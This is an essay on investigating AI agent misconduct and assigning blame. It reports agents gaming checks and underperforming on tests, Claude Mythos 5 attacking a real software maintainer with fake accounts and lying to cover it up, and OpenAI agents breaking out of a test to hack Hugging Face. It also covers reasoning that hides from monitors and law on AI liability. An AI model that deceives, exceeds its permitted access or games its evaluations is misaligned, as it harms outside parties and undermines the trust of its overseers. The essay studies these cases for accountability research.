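A model that writes down a reason for secrecy has understood what its team wants, but it may still have misunderstood what kind of situation it is in. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. Rajamanoharan and Nanda have found that this model often treats its surroundings as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. Lindner and colleagues have found Gemini models that recognise which kind of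 misconduct a test is designed to detect and then deliberately commit it. If that happened here, Gemini interfered because it thought the testers wanted it to.

Another scenario shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model noticed anything wrong. GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder hide from investors a $35,000 payment to the founder's own account, and never wrote that this was fraud. In a second run, it recognised that the figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. The model was therefore able to see the problem, which makes ignorance a less convincing excuse in the first run but doesn't prove that it saw the problem then.

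### Model forensics

In 2026, researchers began to call this kind of investigation model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* divides harmful actions into misalignment, where the system knew it was going against what the user wanted, and mistakes, where it did harm without realising. To tell them apart, investigators read the chain of thought for possible explanations, including mundane ones, and work out what each one predicts. They then change one feature of the situation at a time and rerun it. They can't look up the right answer afterwards, so they also check whether different methods agree.

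Investigators asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to add an automatic error check to a software library and then submit a small file. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the file. Kimi was supposed to fix the errors, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions. Its chain of thought contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

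If Kimi wanted to avoid the work, we would expect it to break the rule less often when there was less work. The rate of rule-breaking did fall smoothly as the investigators reduced the number of errors. If Kimi had mistakenly thought that it shouldn't touch the errors, we would expect it to have sometimes said so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. Both results suggest something like laziness.

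The investigators then let Kimi choose how broadly someone would review its work. A narrow review would have missed the workaround, but Kimi did not choose it more often after cheating. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that Kimi might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice. The lack of a cover-up also doesn't show that Kimi thought the user would approve, because people often break rules knowingly without bothering to hide it.

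Other investigations have found unexpected explanations. DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test after reading documentation about what would happen if it scored too well. It had often taken the documentation as an instruction to do badly, although its behaviour looked like a plan to avoid the consequences. In another case, researchers found that R1 had acted deceptively to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that they had written into its history. The other models they studied did not do this.

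The investigation replaced a sinister explanation with a stranger one, a wish to be consistent, which is still a motive. If R1 lies to match its history, its developers should worry less about secret plans and more about what happens after its first small lie.

Changing one feature at a time can miss a motive if the agent has two, each strong enough by itself. An agent that would break a rule either to save effort or to please its user will still break it when we remove either reason alone, and we might wrongly conclude that neither matters. A small edit can also change more than we intended, for instance by making the situation look more like a test.

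The distinction between misalignment and mistake can also be unclear. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, which the company calls biased reasoning. An agent that overlooks whatever would require it to stop is confused, but its confusion helps it finish the task, much like wishful thinking in people. One could test for this by checking whether the errors mostly favor continuing. An agent that was merely bad at reading the evidence should sometimes mistake a simulation for the real internet and stop unnecessarily.

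### Investigating real incidents

An experimenter can rerun an invented scenario as often as the budget allows. After a real incident, investigators depend on what the company saved and what it will let them use. To rerun it, they need at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and even then they can't replay the agent's interactions with live websites.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish what "motives" drove the misconduct and how training and circumstances produced them. It also wants them to ask whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether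 the company's planned repairs would fix the causes.

To answer these questions, researchers would have to run the same models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, someone would also retrain a model without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour went away. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its own investigation of the break-in was much more limited, since it couldn't run the research model and had agreed not to examine the training. Anthropic later gave METR an initial eight weeks to look into its incidents, with an option to extend.

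METR had already looked for signs of longer-term goals. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. But it was not aware of any agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

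This suggests that most misconduct served the task at hand, as Kimi's did. It doesn't show that agents have no lasting goals, because a lasting goal need not involve seeking power. METR also thought it plausible that agents had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* cautions that it relies mostly on public reports and can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

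The break-in two months later complicated matters because the agents' shared notes kept projects going after the agents that started them had stopped. A goal can therefore outlast a single run even if no one agent keeps it throughout, and investigators who examine agents one at a time could miss it.

### Whether chains of thought give the real reasons

Much of this work starts from what agents write, which can omit what influenced their behavior. In experiments that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's attached data. The hint often made the models switch to the suggested answer, but their reasoning mentioned using it in only 20–30% of cases.

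When a model doesn't mention a reason, that is only weak evidence that the reason didn't affect its answer. Suppose a hint is equally likely to have influenced an answer or not, and that the model mentions a real influence a quarter of the time and never invents one. If its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the hint influenced the answer falls only from 50% to about 43%. Summerfield and colleagues add that nobody has said how often an honest reasoner would leave out such an influence, so the omissions need not be attempts to hide anything.

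Chains of thought are more informative about long tasks. In its May report, METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard problems, and that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out a long series of reasoning steps without it. An agent that plans a break-in over several days will probably have to write down much of the plan, but one that copies a hinted answer doesn't need to. Smith and colleagues note that the most sophisticated deceptions they know of depended on written reasoning, but that researchers might not recognise deception that left no written trace.

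A model's written reasoning could become less reliable as evidence of its motives. Models can do more and more without writing anything down, and future ones might reason in a form that people can't read. Training can also teach a model to leave things out. If developers penalise it for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it.

We can learn more by altering the text and seeing whether the actions change, as Rao suggested for the break-in. In Macar and colleagues' work on blackmail, the sentences about survival hardly affected what the models did, which suggests that the reasoning mostly didn't drive their actions. In another experiment with Kimi K2 Thinking, changing the text did change the model's actions. Researchers told it to write better instructions for an older model that was solving maths problems, and it often cheated by including the answers to the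 practice problems. It stopped cheating when they made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that Kimi had been using poor judgement, not trying to game its score. That is plausible, because a reminder is enough to correct a lapse in judgement. But Kimi may instead have stopped because it expected someone to read its answer. The researchers could check by telling it that nobody would read the answer.

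Written reasoning can also guide an agent even when it is wrong about the world. Rao compares this to a robot in an Isaac Asimov story that runs a power station perfectly because it believes it is serving a god. OpenAI's agents were similarly wrong about how the scorer worked, but their mistaken belief explains days of their work. Whether a chain of thought is honest about an agent's reasons therefore doesn't depend on whether those reasons were good.

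### Whether looking inside the network settles it

If the text is unreliable, researchers can look for the motive in the network itself, but Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this can't replace watching what a model does in many different situations.

Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small program that learns to read some property from a network's internal activity, such as whether the network is processing a true or a false sentence. An early probe of this kind learned from affirmative sentences but failed on sentences containing "not", so it had not found a general representation of truth, though later probes did better.

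Friedman and Duede think that even a good probe might not distinguish belief from acceptance, because both guide what a person says and does. People can accept something for a particular purpose without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's story for the length of a trial. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same when the stakes change, while acceptance depends on what is at stake.

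The interpretation of many disputed experiments depends on telling a motive from confusion. A model that plays along with a fictional company may do things it wouldn't do if it believed the employees were real. To find out whether it is playing along or believes the scenario, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes, no matter what they could see inside the network.

It is similarly hard to tell whether a model has an intention. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it can choose the last word of a line in advance, but another candidate for that word may also influence how it writes the line. The philosopher Williams took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its choice as a person with an intention is. Friedman and Duede reply that people also make plans that leave a second option open. The same internal activity could therefore reflect a weak commitment or a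 sensible backup plan. To tell which, we would have to see what the model does when its first choice becomes impossible.

Friedman and Duede want research on the insides of models to begin with behaviour, as research on electric fish did. These fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and biologists had studied how they respond to signals that cover the whole body. They had to watch the fish hunt to learn that prey produces much narrower signals, and this led them to a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed. Anthropic's steering experiments with Claude similarly combine the study of behaviour with the study of the model's insides.

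Looking inside a model may also fail to reveal a real motive. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can strike. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, yet the program may have no part that represents them, because it finds each one by a new search through possible moves. If a model's deceptions arose in a similar way, a search for a "deception" pattern in its network would find nothing, even though the model kept deceiving people.

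## Whether harm to people changes what agents do

An agent is behaviourally indifferent to people if it acts the same way whether or not they would get hurt. A counterfactual test can check this by changing only what the agent knows about its victims.

An agent that harms people may not have noticed the harm, may have noticed it and given it no weight, or may have believed that the people weren't real. If it gives people some weight but missed the harm, it should stop when someone points the harm out. If it thought the people were part of a simulation, it should stop when it learns that they are real. An agent that gives people no weight will carry on in both cases. But an agent may also carry on because it doesn't believe what it reads, which complicates the best experiment so far.

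### An attack on a real maintainer

The experiment grew out of an accident during a hacking challenge that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) held in July 2026. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, which had to steal a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and the usual hacking safeguards off. AISI found that in 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

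XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run, which appears to be the one Christiano mentioned in Toronto. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods. When they failed, it concluded that the target network got software from the code-sharing site GitHub, and it chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a malicious change to the project. An outside developer warned that the code was malicious, and Mythos 5 used a fake account to make it look safe. It also called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix it while trying to put the malicious code back. Nobody approved the change, and the attack ended only when the model reached its text limit.

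According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the organisers had invented them, so perhaps it was just wrong about whether they were real.

### Replaying the attack with the facts corrected

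UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a study that tested this possibility. The full results are in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues.

An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The investigators took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would have consequences for real people. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator made up realistic results for its commands so that nothing reached the internet. The investigators ran it 25 times at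 each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

The clarifications did not change the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared the next step. But the investigators also questioned the model directly at the same point, and after about four clarifications it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

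Then they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The new section repeated that the maintainer was real, but the summary had already made that clear, so the order itself probably made the difference. An agent that obeys explicit orders but doesn't care about harm to people would behave much like this. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI can be safe without being kind. But one of the 16 clarifications had already put the maintainer off limits, so Mythos 5 didn't obey the rule every time it was stated.

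Two details make the result harder to read as plain indifference. First, the edited summary still listed the malicious change among the next steps, so the model had to choose between its own plan and the corrections. People who take over a half-finished job from someone's notes may also follow the plan and skim the warnings. Second, one clarification was that nothing in the target network used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not reach the data. An agent that cared only about the data should then have tried something else, but Mythos 5 kept going. This suggests that it was disregarding inconvenient facts in general, not just facts about who would get hurt.

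### Judging an act harmful and being moved by the judgement

Someone can sincerely say that speeding endangers pedestrians and still speed on the way to work, unaffected by that opinion. So we learn little about how people will drive by asking for their views on road safety.

Many AI models have the same gap between their answers and their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the replays on other models, and six of the seven in their main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. But when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic. The Decoder reports a similar pattern in the institute's tests of cheating, where GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them.

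However, the copy that attacked was not the copy that answered the question, and it may never have considered whether anyone would get hurt. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm. In the other runs, it would be more accurate to say that the model could have recognised the harm but didn't consider it. This is a weak defence, because what people think to check depends partly on what they care about.

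An easy way to learn more would be to ask the attacking copy whether the code would harm a real person, and keep the answer in its context. A similar reminder stopped Kimi K2 Thinking from cheating. If the model wrote "this would harm a real person" and then submitted the malicious code in the next step, inattention could no longer explain the attack.

Timing may matter too. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the findings, models attacked less if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once an attack was under way. The institute's replays began mid-attack, after the agent had posted a booby-trapped bug report on the maintainer's project. This makes them a severe test, and better evidence of how hard it is to stop an attack than of how readily an agent starts one.

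### Mistakes that all favour carrying on

Mythos 5 was capable of telling that its targets were real. In an earlier incident, the model had uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. That error was more excusable, since Anthropic found that its instructions had described a simulation without internet access.

According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, when separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of the model's commands out of context, they judged that the results came from real systems 79% of the time. During the incident, the model recognised the results as real in 1% of its actions, attributed them to the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in 27%.

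Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 invalid arguments that models gave in the replays for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about this, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, which many human developers keep in their projects. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although Mythos 5 was released in June 2026. It sometimes argued that no responsible organiser would have it attack a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger.

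The investigators saw no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion. They also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, with all 16 clarifications in place. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated and the attack was useful, though the new evidence didn't justify this. Another model, which reviewed only the commands and their results, judged them to be evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one run.

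Because the errors all point the same way, Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 engages in a form of "motivated reasoning", and that the motivation is probably to complete its task. Its belief that nobody real would get hurt only partly explains the attack, because this motivation helped produce the belief.

When an agent excuses harm by saying that the people affected are simulated, the excuse may be evidence that it isn't completely indifferent to them. Someone who finds a wallet and wants to keep it may decide that the owner is rich and won't miss the money, while someone who gave the owner no thought would simply keep it. Similarly, an agent with no regard for people has no use for the idea that they are simulated, unless something else, such as training, makes the idea useful. If developers penalise models for openly planning to hurt real people, a model may learn to plan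 the same attack under a description that sounds harmless. Such descriptions could also mislead anyone who monitors the model's reasoning.

### Why newer models attacked less

The institute also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common such attacks are. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not go through with an attack.

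| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
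| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect record, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with the same priorities might have attacked. The other common reason, "out of scope or harmful", combines a rule with a concern for people, and we would need to separate the two. In the replays, models that did not continue the attack typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place, which suggests that the rule often matters more. Staying within the rules from then on doesn't require an agent to clean up, but concern for the maintainer would be a reason to remove the bug report or at least warn them.

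The later Claude models did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later Claude models did so much more often. A model that holds back because it recognises a test may care about its grade, about people, or about neither.

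UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. But in 89% of runs it also stated, correctly, that the results of its commands were fabricated. If it believed this, its attacks are little evidence of how it would treat a real maintainer. Apollo Research, which tested the model before its release, found its own results hard to use because Astra so often knew it was being tested, according to the AI newsletter Transformer.

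### When thinking about harm changes what a model does

Models sometimes changed what they did after judging an act harmful. In some of the replays that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, a model reasoned about harm and dropped its plan to attack one target, but later attacked the maintainer. In one of the 100 hacking challenges, Claude Opus 5 refused to hijack a public software project, calling this "categorically out of scope and not something I will do".

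If this was concern, it is less clear whom it was for. In giving its reason, Opus 5 mentioned the limits of the task but not the people who use the software. A model may also avoid anything that resembles what it has learned to refuse, without concern for anyone in particular.

The agent's secrecy is evidence that it wasn't acting out of concern for the researchers, who could have relied on bad results, or perhaps for the public that safety research is supposed to protect. OpenAI says that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many such tasks. An employee who quietly botches a project they consider unethical may be acting on principle, but they're also deceiving their colleagues.

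In the hacking challenges, Mythos 5 wrote about real-world harm in 40% of the runs in which it attacked, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 99%. A model can therefore think about harm in nearly every attack and still go ahead. On a charitable reading, Astra believed its targets were fake and would act on its doubts if real harm were at stake. Researchers could test who such doubts are about by keeping the task fixed and varying whether the attack would harm a human maintainer, another AI agent, or nobody.

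### What attack and cheating rates can tell us

How far we can generalise from one model depends on how much models differ. In the institute's hacking challenges, the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code ranged from 0% to 60% across models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5 were at opposite ends of that range, although the same company made both.

A feature that all these models share can't explain why they differ. They all predict text and learned from human writing, so "it's only a process" and "it's playing a human character" don't explain the differences without more detail about the process or the character. "AI is indifferent to people" has the same problem. Any of these claims could be true of every model in the table, but to predict which models attack, we would still need to know what their developers did differently.

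Even the ranking of the models can change from one test to another. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the authorised target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the institute's scenarios, Astra did worse, at 32% to Sol's 7%.

Some tests measure cheating in general, which is only an indirect measure of regard for people. In separate work, UK AISI counted as cheating any action that went outside the scope of the task or that the rules explicitly prohibited. That definition covers both guessing the password of the computer that runs the test, as Mythos 5 did in several runs, and deceiving a volunteer into approving malware. Only the deception has a human victim. An agent might also follow every rule without caring about anyone, or game a test because it wants to please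 its user. In the earlier example of the two plans, a penalty for cheating would lead an agent with no concern for people to choose the honest plan. A test of regard for people has to keep the rules and penalties the same and change only whether someone gets hurt.

### Results that a process explanation covers equally well

The view that agents have no motives can explain the gap between what models say and what they do at least as well as callousness can. Developers train models both to answer questions about harm and to finish long tasks, and what a model learns from one kind of training need not carry over to the other. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something similar. Training also rewards models for following explicit orders, which can explain the effect of "DO NOT ATTACK". Differences in training could produce the spread between models, whether or not any of them has motives.

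The replays in which a model dropped one target and later attacked the maintainer are harder to interpret. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests might make it abandon any plan that resembles such a request, and the plan against the maintainer may have resembled one less. But the model would behave the same way if it was concerned for people and that concern weakened as its other options ran out.

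The one-sided excuses are the hardest result to explain without a motive. A file of instructions, a date and a low number of downloads have little in common as text, yet Mythos 5 used all of them to conclude that it could continue. A defender of the process view could say that a model tends to write whatever fits the text so far, so halfway through an attack it writes text in which the attack makes sense. Järviniemi and colleagues propose instead that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them complete the task. A lasting tendency of that kind is a motive in the sense used here.

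A new challenge could help to decide between the two explanations. It could be modelled on programs in which companies invite outsiders to attack their live systems and pay for any flaws they find. The agent would spend hours working on what it takes to be a simulated site, then learn that only a flaw in a real one will count. It should keep insisting that the site is simulated if it writes whatever fits its earlier text, but start finding bad reasons to believe that the site is real if it reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish.

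## Who is to blame when no one intended the harm

The maintainer whom Mythos 5 deceived had a fair complaint, whether the model persuaded itself to carry out the attack or just wrote what fitted its earlier text. The UK AI Security Institute had left internet access on, Anthropic had trained the model, and the model had written the lies. Nobody at either organisation wanted this. Many people who object to attributing motives to AI agents have cases like this in mind. They fear that if we call an agent the culprit, we will stop looking for the people responsible.

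### The charge that talk of motives protects companies

Gizmodo reports that the economist Christian Catalini objected to Patel's story of agent civilizations, saying that such language "points attention at the wrong problem and the wrong solution". Catalini holds that the model did not want to escape, and that researchers at AI labs want to win a race and security slows them down. Seth also worried that Patel's framing could distract people from OpenAI's lax sandboxing.

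In Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio compares these systems to a pinball machine whose engineers ought to know how its levers interact. OpenAI's staff removed the safeguards, set impossible tasks and didn't monitor the run. Salvaggio writes that if we leave those decisions out, only a "system from nowhere" remains to blame. Khlaaf told Amanpour and Company that the story helps OpenAI by excusing the company and making its models look extremely powerful. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr argues more generally that humanising AI systems helps their creators dodge responsibility.

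Goedecke finds this argument puzzling and points out that if overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to show that interns are "stochastic" to blame OpenAI. The company is responsible for its agents whether or not they resemble people.

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport imagines someone who straps a weedwhacker to a dog, hoping it will tidy the garden. If the dog jumps the fence and damages some cars, we blame whoever had the idea. Newport concludes that OpenAI was "spectacularly negligent". That seems right, but it doesn't depend on whether the AI has motives, since a dog has plenty and they don't excuse its owner.

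The comparison with interns is less straightforward in law. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. They can avoid this if the employee was off on "a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834. The word "rogue" isn't entirely harmless, because it suggests this exception. The exception would be a poor defence for OpenAI, since its agents were trying to pass the test it had given them, and a company can also be at fault for supervising its staff badly.

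Companies can avoid blame even if an AI agent is described as a mere process, without motives. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the deployer, the business client and the end user can each blame one of the others.

### What experiments show about wording and blame

Goedecke discusses who deserves the blame, while the critics also predict who will get it. They predict that wording changes how much of a mind people see in an AI, and that seeing a mind in it leads people to blame the company less.

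There is good evidence for the first step. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 470 American adults who knew little about AI. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines that predict words, as useful tools, or as companions. A fourth group watched no video. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how capable language models are of 40 things, such as reasoning, having intentions and getting hungry.

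| Portrayal | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|
| No video | 2.89 |
| Machine | 2.80 |
| Tool | 2.90 |
| Companion | 3.37 |

The companion video raised the average by about half a point, and it also raised ratings for abilities it never mentioned. Judging by the published standard errors, the increase in the average is roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The machine video made no reliable difference, which suggests that explaining the mechanism may not stop people from seeing minds in AI. But the companion video likened a language model to a caring friend, which goes well beyond saying that an agent wanted to pass a test, and Chen and colleagues didn't ask about blame.

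The evidence for the second step is weaker. Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024) found that people who see an AI as having more of a mind blame it more for moral wrongs. Blaming the AI more doesn't have to mean blaming anyone else less, since we can blame both a burglar and the guard who fell asleep.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites several earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, people who read about an AI committing a moral violation judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another, people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines and expected developers to pay more. Two experiments on driving had opposite results on whether people blame automated drivers more or less than human ones.

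The mock-juror study compares how people divide fault when they can blame the AI with how they divide it once they no longer can. This matters because a court can't collect damages from software, so jurors who blame the AI may unintentionally reduce what the victim recovers. Suppose jurors assign 40% of the fault to an AI, 35% to the company and 25% to the victim, and then have to reassign the AI's share. If they divide it in proportion, the company ends up with about 58% and the victim with 42%. If they give all of it to the victim, the victim ends up with 65%, and in many US states someone who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing.

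The critics' claim that motive talk shifts blame away from companies is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test the whole claim by giving people two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in with the same facts, one with "wanted" and "tried" and one without, and asking how much OpenAI should pay. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, have built something similar with a simulated robot that drives to the same bookshelf each time but describes the trip in terms of its beliefs, the purpose of the movement, or low-level operations. They present sample conversations but no survey of observers. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review 21 concerns about treating AI as human-like and still call for controlled research on how framing affects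 human agency.

### Whether reporters should stop writing "going rogue"

In *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (Columbia Journalism Review, October 2026), Anika Collier Navaroli describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without help, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. Journalists have to choose their words before the experiments are done, and Navaroli advises them not to borrow such language from AI companies. She cites guidance from the Associated Press: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." The agency recommends explaining what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

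Most of this is good advice, and "rogue" is a bad word even if agents have motives, because it suggests that their makers couldn't have foreseen the trouble. But if reporters avoided "want" altogether, readers would find it hard to understand why OpenAI's agents carried on for days after they had the answer. A reporter could describe the agents' purpose and still make clear who was responsible by writing that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI would score them, after the company had switched off its safeguards and failed to monitor them. Navaroli's relative also had, in her words, "a ton of motivation", but if the child had run up a bill, the hotel would have sent it to an adult.

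Officials don't seem to find it difficult to decide whom to blame. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They used the kind of verb critics dislike, saying that OpenAI's agent "escaped the testing environment", but they still addressed their complaint to the company.

Laws need more careful wording than news reports. The think tank Brookings warns that statutes that describe AI with human verbs can fail to match what engineers build and can encourage untestable claims about understanding. For example, a law requiring an AI to "understand" a patient's request would give a hospital nothing definite to check.

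### How the law handles harm without a guilty mind

Courts regularly apply several standards to harm that nobody wanted. A person intends a harm if they aim at it or, in many areas of law, know it is practically certain to follow. A person is reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care, whether or not they noticed the risk. Under strict liability, a person who does something especially dangerous, such as keeping a tiger, has to pay for the harm even if they were careful.

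In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand turned negligence into a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours, and someone on board could have noticed the leak in time to save it. Hand proposed that an owner is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that monitoring a hacking test costs $200,000 and would prevent a break-in that has a 5% chance of happening and would do $10 million of damage. The expected loss is $500,000, so a company that skips the monitoring is negligent. The formula has no term for what the barge, or the agent, wanted.

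The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin want to treat AI in this way. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they point out that many legal rules depend on a state of mind. If AI programs have no intentions, a company could escape liability by letting a program do something that would be illegal if a person did it with the wrong intention. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards instead. The law can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. These standards would apply to the people and organisations that build and use the AI, because it acts on their behalf.

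Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement has to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Suppose Rathbun's article had contained a damaging falsehood and a court had treated Shambaugh as a public figure. The operator claimed not to have read the article beforehand, so if the agent had no state of mind, the lawsuit might fail because no one had the required knowledge or recklessness. Ayres and Balkin reply that the rule exists to keep people from being afraid to speak, and a program can't be afraid. They would compare the agent to a badly designed product and ask whether those who made and supplied it took reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

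In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue instead that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and that in high-stakes settings developers should build agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users want them to. They note that models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. In the break-in, OpenAI's agents recognised that they had no authority to attack Hugging Face, so they could presumably have applied a law against hacking. But they attacked anyway, and an agent has no money to pay a fine. A duty on the agent would work only if companies had a strong incentive to build agents that obey it.

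Ayres and Balkin's title describes AI agents as "without intentions," which is open to dispute, since an agent that spends days trying to influence its score has something that works like an intention. Their proposal doesn't depend on this premise, though, because even if agents do have intentions, objective standards spare a victim from having to prove what happened inside a neural network.

### California's case against OpenAI

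On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls.

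The state accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about safety. It also claims that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI or its agents meant to harm anyone.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. It also says that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would be $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The state also wants the company to give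 up profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could cost far more.

The complaint also bears on the dispute over language. The California Attorney General argues that the attack was foreseeable because the models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". The state is using a description of how agents tend to pursue goals against the company. Salvaggio and Catalini are right that talk of motives can distract from a company's decisions, but those decisions look worse if the company knew about the motive, just as someone who knows that their dog bites has less excuse for leaving the gate open.

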